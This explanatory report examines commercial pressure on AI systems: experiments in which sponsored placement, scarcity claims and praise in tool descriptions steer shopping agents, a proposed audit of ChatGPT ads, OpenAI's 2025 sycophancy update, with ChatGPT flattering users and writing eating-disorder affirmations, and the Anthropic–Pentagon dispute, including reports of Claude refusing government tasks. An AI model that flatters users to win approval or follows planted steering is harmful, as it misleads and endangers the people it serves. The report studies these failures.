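*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in nine imitation online marketplaces, using shopping tasks with exactly one best product. Each task had a plain version without commercial steering and a version with eight kinds of it, including sponsored placement, hidden costs and claims of scarcity. Products and prices were the same in both. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the plain version and 17.3% of the time with steering.

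Of the influences tested, sponsored placement had the largest effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a low reasoning setting. By itself, it cut how often the model bought the best product from 100% to 63.3%. In another test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 trials and bought it in 48.

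More reasoning helped in small marketplaces but not in very large ones. In a marketplace with over 2,000 products and all the steering switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol on a high reasoning setting never bought the best product in 50 attempts, because it always stopped at the first of 88 pages of results. It bought the best product 80% of the time when a procedure made it define the user's goal first and check its decision before buying.

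Praise has a similar effect when agents choose software tools. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tool descriptions. Adding four kinds of praise to one description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the descriptions were identical, the models chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

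Labels may protect agents better than they protect people. In an exploratory part of Wang's study, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of five models chose the promoted tool, by 26 to 34 percentage points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found that a sponsored tag made shopping agents less likely to choose a product, but that an "Overall Pick" tag raised the likelihood by much more. A marketplace could therefore steer agents with its own endorsements even if it labeled every ad. *Ads for Agents* reports that Wadi and Ma (2026) found the sponsored tag deterred agents less when the system prompt said they worked for a booking platform.

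### What this means for ChatGPT

None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT favors advertisers. Wu and colleagues put sponsors' names into the answering model's instructions, which OpenAI says it does not do. Their results show what could happen if OpenAI did, and the studies of users suggest that few people would notice.

ChatGPT's separate ads most resemble the neutral placement that had little effect on people's choices in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are closer to the flight-booking assistant, because a business pays for the conversation itself.

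Outside researchers have begun to examine ads in the live version of ChatGPT. One study used 91 simulated accounts to collect 3,602 ads and found them clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, according to Communicate. This confirms that the ads are displayed separately, but an answer could still favor an advertiser whose ad appears in its own box below.

### A test of answer independence

A randomized experiment could check more of OpenAI's promise from outside. Researchers would recruit about 100 companies that planned to advertise in ChatGPT and decide by lot which began at once and which waited two months. Simulated users would then ask the same questions about both groups' products, some in accounts that showed ads and some in accounts that did not. For each type of account, the researchers would calculate:

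Advertising gap = share of answers recommending brands that have started − share recommending brands still waiting

Random timing matters because companies often start advertising when they launch a product or are already becoming popular, and either could change ChatGPT's answers. The ad-free accounts would help identify the cause of any gap.

| Gap in accounts with ads | Gap in ad-free accounts | Most likely explanation |
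|---|---|---|
| No | No | No influence large enough for the test to detect |
| Yes | No | Information about ads is reaching the answering model |
| Yes | Yes | A shared cause, such as training that favors advertisers or new web pages about their campaigns |

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ads may appear for eligible users of the free version and the Go subscription. Accounts on more expensive subscriptions could therefore serve as the ad-free group, but free accounts with ads turned off would make a better comparison because subscribers who pay more may get a different model.

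If ChatGPT normally recommends a brand in 20% of relevant answers, detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 answers per group by the usual statistical standards, or 26,000 for all four groups. The real number would be higher because answers about the same brand resemble one another, but it still looks feasible, since the study of 91 accounts ran more than 127,000 conversations. Researchers should also expect to end up with fewer accounts than planned. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) planned for 1,120 accounts and set up 826.

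The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. When a question lists brands, researchers should vary the order, because shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) chose the first option 56.3% of the time. They should remove the ads before anyone classifies the answers, use more than one judge, and have people check a sample. They should not rely only on asking ChatGPT why it recommended a brand, because in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the order of the options affected models' choices but was missing from their stated reasons.

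The test could miss a change that helped all advertisers equally, such as more frequent suggestions to buy something. Researchers could look for this by asking successive versions of ChatGPT questions that need no purchase, such as why someone cannot sleep, and comparing the answers. An increase in suggestions would not establish OpenAI's motive, since users might like them. To learn the motive, an auditor would need OpenAI's records of which versions it compared and why it released the one it chose.

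## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the use of approval ratings in release decisions

OpenAI has explained one decision to update ChatGPT in unusual detail because the decision went wrong. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so the case helps show whether a chatbot company has reasons to please its users too much even without advertisers.

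ChatGPT's flattery ranged from silly to dangerous. When a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

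### How approval ratings entered training

On April 29, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the feedback worked.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to sample requests, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong with an answer, but people also tend to approve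 of answers that agree with them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can change a model's behavior. Suppose OpenAI combines two signals:

Total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval score

where w is the weight on users' approval. A candid answer about a bad business plan gets a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5. A flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer earns more reward until w passes one third, and after that the flattering one does.

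The example also shows how testing changes separately can miss the problem. If two changes to training each add 0.2 to w, the candid answer still scores higher with either one alone, but together they raise w to 0.4 and training starts to favor flattery. OpenAI described a similar problem. Its changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial when tested individually, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not published the weights it actually used.

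### Good test results and a warning from staff

The best outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by *New York Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on a small share of users, and staff called the version that did best HH.

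| Check before release | Result for HH | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No release test specifically measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Good enough to proceed | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked it | It measured approval, which training had just rewarded |
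| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt it was slightly off | OpenAI gave their judgment less weight than the numbers |

OpenAI could have avoided the gap in its offline tests. Its rules discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

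OpenAI's safety tests included questions about suicide and health. But a model can answer a single question about suicide well and still encourage someone's delusions over weeks of conversation. OpenAI also tested the model for some kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, but used the results mainly to track progress, not to block a release.

The user trial was probably the most misleading check, because it repeated the error in training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns, to judge whether the model had improved. The averages from such a trial can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in a trial of 100,000. Even if the update had made all of them worse, the average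 rating would hardly have changed, and some of them might have given a thumbs-up to a chatbot that endorsed their delusions.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, came closest to catching the problem. One member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

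The warning sounds much clearer in the employees' account than in OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts could both be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside formal testing.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later admitted that "this was the wrong call". The decision fits Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of work that is hard to measure.

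### The rollback

OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI told users that the earlier version it restored had "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version but left a milder sycophancy in a product that had 500 million weekly users.

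### What journalists reported about growth targets

OpenAI does not discuss business goals in either of its accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, began measuring in detail how often people used it. Some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and four employees said that people who tried HH were more likely to return each day.

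OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company looked at whether users returned because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people may also return because a chatbot flatters them or they are lonely. OpenAI had some evidence of this from a monthlong study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the fall of 2024. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but either way, frequent use was weak evidence that ChatGPT was helping someone.

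In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set OpenAI's most explicit growth target, 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This target came too late to explain the April decision, but it shows that OpenAI was still setting targets for use after seeing what chasing users' approval could do.

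### New release rules and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI kept at least part of this promise. It published the results of sycophancy tests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found a significant improvement, but GPT-5 still responded poorly when people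 described feeling addicted to chatbots. The promise to block releases is harder to check, because the public may never learn about a release that OpenAI blocks.

Many users disliked it when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and some complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. OpenAI had known for months that versions of GPT-4o were too sycophantic. It later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

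OpenAI may have had good reasons to restore the older model. Removing a familiar chatbot overnight can distress the people most attached to it, and adults may reasonably want to choose which model they use. But OpenAI restored it only for paying customers, which is hard to explain by concern for vulnerable users alone.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then, removing it put far less revenue at risk than it would have the previous August.

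### What the lawsuits allege

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. This count cannot establish how often ChatGPT caused these crises, and few of the best-known cases depend on the version that OpenAI withdrew.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. He died on April 11, two weeks before the HH update, which therefore cannot have contributed. The suit alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. According to Fortune (2025), it also alleges that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The Decoder reports that the family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

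OpenAI denies responsibility. In its court filing, it blamed "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, among other things, according to LexisNexis, citing NBC. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to handle such cases with care and respect. It also argued that the family had quoted selectively from his chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

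In February 2026 a California judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). The lawyers who requested the grouping argued that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent, through its memory, its humanlike manner and "heightened sycophancy". Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated cases by December. One was filed by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. The suit also covers earlier conversations about philosophy, but it alleges that Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, after GPT-4o's retirement, so those exchanges presumably involved a newer model. If the allegations are true, replacing GPT-4o did not solve the problem.

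A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but someone suing over a service usually has to prove that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI had argued that the family's separate suit in state court should block the federal one, so the ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

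State governments have made the most direct claim about commercial motives. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states still have to prove these allegations.

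### Commercial pressure without advertising

ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, but OpenAI could still gain from more frequent use because people who return often are more likely to subscribe. If an update had led one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users to start paying $20 a month, it would have brought in $120 million a year. A growing audience also helped OpenAI raise money from investors. Advertising later became another way to earn money from frequent use, so a company that gives up ads removes only part of the incentive to encourage it.

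The public evidence suggests that OpenAI's measures of a good update overlapped with its measures of commercial success, so good results could outweigh a warning from its own staff. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knowingly accepted harm to users in exchange for growth. A nonprofit with no commercial motive could have made the same mistake if it trained its chatbot on users' ratings, because it is easy to believe that people know which answers are good for them.

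The quick rollback is weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety first, because its most vocal users hated the update and withdrawing it was also good for business. OpenAI faced a harder test that August, when paying customers wanted GPT-4o back even though it was the riskier model, and the company restored their access.

Internal records could show how much weight executives gave to daily return rates when they approved HH. The plaintiffs in the California cases expect to request terabytes of data from OpenAI, and that data may include such records.

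## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the last two limits on military use of Claude or lose its government business. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defense contractor. Anthropic sued in two courts. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's judgment of August 27, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

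### From the 2025 agreement to the ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The usage policy's two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, applied throughout this period. The D.C. Circuit's later appeals ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a target by itself, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike.

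In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded an any-lawful-use clause, which would let it and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows, even if Anthropic's usage policy prohibits it. Such a clause does not permit illegal surveillance or unlawful killing, but it leaves the decision to the customer and its lawyers where the law is unclear or doesn't address a use.

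Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, so the Pentagon got much of what it wanted through ordinary negotiation, but the two limits remained. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made the demand general policy by instructing officials to include "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a rule that covered all suppliers.

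Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Lin described the private negotiations as respectful, but both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

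Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account of the meeting the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

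Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

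Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3. They relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before, the first working day after the two posts. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The arguments over who sets the limits

The Pentagon argues that a private supplier must not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law, but the public has no such control over Anthropic. Hegseth made this point in his post, objecting to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the military. The military also buys from many companies and would be hard to run if each wrote its own rules of war into its contracts.

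Michael cited two incidents to show that the concern was practical. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive later spoke to another software supplier and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence showing what had worried the executive or that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. Before the February 27 orders, Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

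Even so, a commander could reasonably dislike having to call a company for permission during an operation. The term "mass surveillance" also has no obvious boundary, and the two sides could disagree about it at a bad moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, and filed a brief for the government in the other case.

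Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the limits. First, Amodei told the Pentagon that, based on Anthropic's training and testing, Claude was not reliable enough for either use. Models can misjudge unfamiliar situations, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill someone before anyone could correct it. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

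Second, Anthropic believed that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to legally read public posts and buy location records from data brokers. Analysts who had to combine such records by hand could follow only a few people, but a model could combine them for millions. If each step is lawful, a contract clause allowing any lawful use permits the whole program.

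Both of Anthropic's reasons have weaknesses. The reliability argument will weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon tests each model itself and may judge the risk differently. The argument about the law will last longer, but the usual way to fix an outdated law is to pass a new one, and it is fair to ask why a company should fill the gap in the meantime. Anthropic's best answer is that it only declined to sell its product for two purposes. That is much less of a veto when the Pentagon can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said there were many.

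The word "veto" also exaggerates what Anthropic could do. The two limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might have learned of a violation only from a leak or a news report. It could then have complained of a breach of contract or refused to supply the next model. The limits gave Americans less protection than people might have assumed from the public argument, because they depended on officials keeping to the terms, and nobody outside the government could check whether they did.

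### How the government applied pressure

The government's measures differed greatly in how much of Anthropic's business they put at risk.

| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier | Loses its own Pentagon contracts | Lawful, and Anthropic agrees |
| Supply chain risk designation | Also loses work on military systems through other contractors | Lin struck down one designation; the D.C. Circuit upheld the other |
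| Presidential order to agencies | Loses all federal customers | Blocked by Lin |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Loses any customer or partner that also supplies the military | Blocked by Lin |
| Defense Production Act | Must supply Claude without the two limits | Threatened but not used |

Any customer can **choose another supplier**. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. If the Pentagon had simply done that, Anthropic would have lost only its own agreement and any new military business it might have won.

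**Excluding a product from military systems** affects contracts between other companies and the Pentagon. For example, a contractor building an intelligence system that uses Claude would have to replace Claude or give up the work. Congress created the first of these powers in 2010, when it feared that foreign-made or counterfeit parts would expose military networks to attack.

The exclusion has limits. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told Lin that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They said contractors could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

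**Barring contractors from dealing with the company** goes much further, because it uses other companies' dependence on the military. Lin's March ruling, reproduced on a web page titled *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, gives the example of a company that runs its customer service chatbot on Claude. Under Hegseth's order, that company could not be a defense contractor. The president's order to agencies was similarly broad and would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

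The government conceded in court that no law authorized Hegseth's order to contractors, but it never withdrew the order and would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced the order without legal proceedings, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

**Compelling supply** would have kept Claude in military use and removed Anthropic's limits. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, gives the president powers over private production needed for national defense. Lin thought the threat to use the act undermined the government's case, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The two ideas are partly compatible, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry about who controls it. But if the Pentagon feared sabotage, forcing an unwilling company to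 keep supplying the product would have been a strange solution.

### The estimated commercial damage

Anthropic estimated in a declaration it filed in the California case that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. If all the restrictions took effect, the company expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon.

The declaration's figure is a forecast of what would happen if the courts let every restriction stand, whereas Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company as saying that the designation had already cost it billions. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to rebut the forecast. The government instead cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because on March 26 she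 had suspended the restrictions at issue in her court.

Her order did not suspend Hegseth's exclusion of Claude under a second law, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing military purchases during a war. Anthropic's total revenue still grew rapidly for the rest of the year. This suggests that the wider ban on contractors, which the courts kept from taking full effect, was a much greater commercial threat than losing the Pentagon's business.

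Customers can also respond more strongly than the law requires. After the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling did not require this, but a cautious contractor may decide that changing models is cheaper than finding out exactly where Claude is allowed.

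The case may also influence other companies. Suppose refusing a government demand would cost a company a $100 million contract. If it also sees a one-in-twenty chance of wider restrictions that would cost it $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing doubles to $200 million. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

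### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Challenges under the newer law, passed in 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic took its other claims to the district court in California, and filed both cases on March 9.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
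| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Actions under review | The designation and both February 27 orders | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
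| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2–1, September 25 |

**The wording of the laws** explains part of the difference. Lin concluded that § 3252 covers covert attacks by hostile parties, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Under § 4713, the risk can come from "any person", so the government did not need to show that Anthropic was an enemy. § 4713 also uses "manipulate" where § 3252 uses "subvert". "Manipulate" is arguably broader, and may cover changes that a supplier makes openly and for reasons it considers good.

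**The judges also focused on different technical risks.** Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped defending Michael's claim in California. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and noted that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides whether to install it.

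The D.C. Circuit's majority was more concerned with restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. According to Reuters, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Such a shutdown could happen even if Anthropic had no access to the model and meant no harm. The Pentagon's own tests would reduce the risk but could not cover every situation in a war.

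Anthropic said that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the majority treated that unreliability as a reason to exclude it. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. If unpredictability is the problem, buying from another company does not solve it. The Pentagon replied that it needs to trust the supplier of a product it cannot fully inspect, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

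Removing the two limits from the contract would not have changed how Anthropic had trained the model. Government lawyers told Lin that they feared secret changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. That position is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare Anthropic the sanctions if it accepted the terms.

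The two courts also disagreed about motive, which the wording of the laws cannot explain. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company had called for more AI regulation. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

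The government argued that it would have judged Anthropic just as risky if the company had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Those two years are an imperfect comparison, since Hegseth's January memo had made the limits unacceptable in new contracts. A private refusal might well have ended the relationship, but it seems less likely that it would have led to a ban on using Claude at the National Endowment for the Arts.

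Lin, unlike the D.C. Circuit, was reviewing the government's broader orders, so she could compare the stated danger with everything the government had done in response, including the order to contractors that it admitted was unlawful. She also considered the government's later conduct. In April it began discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started deploying it. The government argued that its willingness to keep negotiating showed the dispute was not about speech, but Lin thought it showed that officials did not believe Anthropic would sabotage them.

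The rulings also differ on procedure. Under § 4713, the Pentagon must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but it can delay both when national security is urgently at stake. The D.C. Circuit accepted the process Anthropic received after its exclusion. According to the Clearinghouse's docket, the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider reached Anthropic by June 4, three months after the exclusion. Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing under § 3252. She thought an earlier exchange could have corrected the mistake about Anthropic's access to installed models.

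She found other procedural failures. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. His letters to the congressional committees did not mention any.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

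Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. According to the Clearinghouse, she disagreed over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as saying at the May hearing that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness" and that the designation was "a spectacular overreach by the department".

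Maliciousness matters because § 4713 lists sabotage and malicious changes before the general phrase "otherwise manipulate". That phrase could cover only similarly hostile acts, which would exclude an open disagreement over contract terms, or "manipulate" could have its ordinary meaning. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind weigh against the majority's reading.

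On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what might count as one.

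On November 20, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose if the court rehears the case.

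The government had also appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The Washington case had not settled by mid-November, when the Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing.

For now, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It cannot enforce Hegseth's order against contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, and civilian agencies cannot carry out the president's ban.

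## Governments as both customers and regulators of AI companies

Anthropic's competitors accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon late on February 27, 2026, hours after Anthropic's deadline passed (Liang, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Google followed in April. On May 1, the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A month later, the government, already a customer of these companies, also began to restrict when some of them could release new models.

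### The terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

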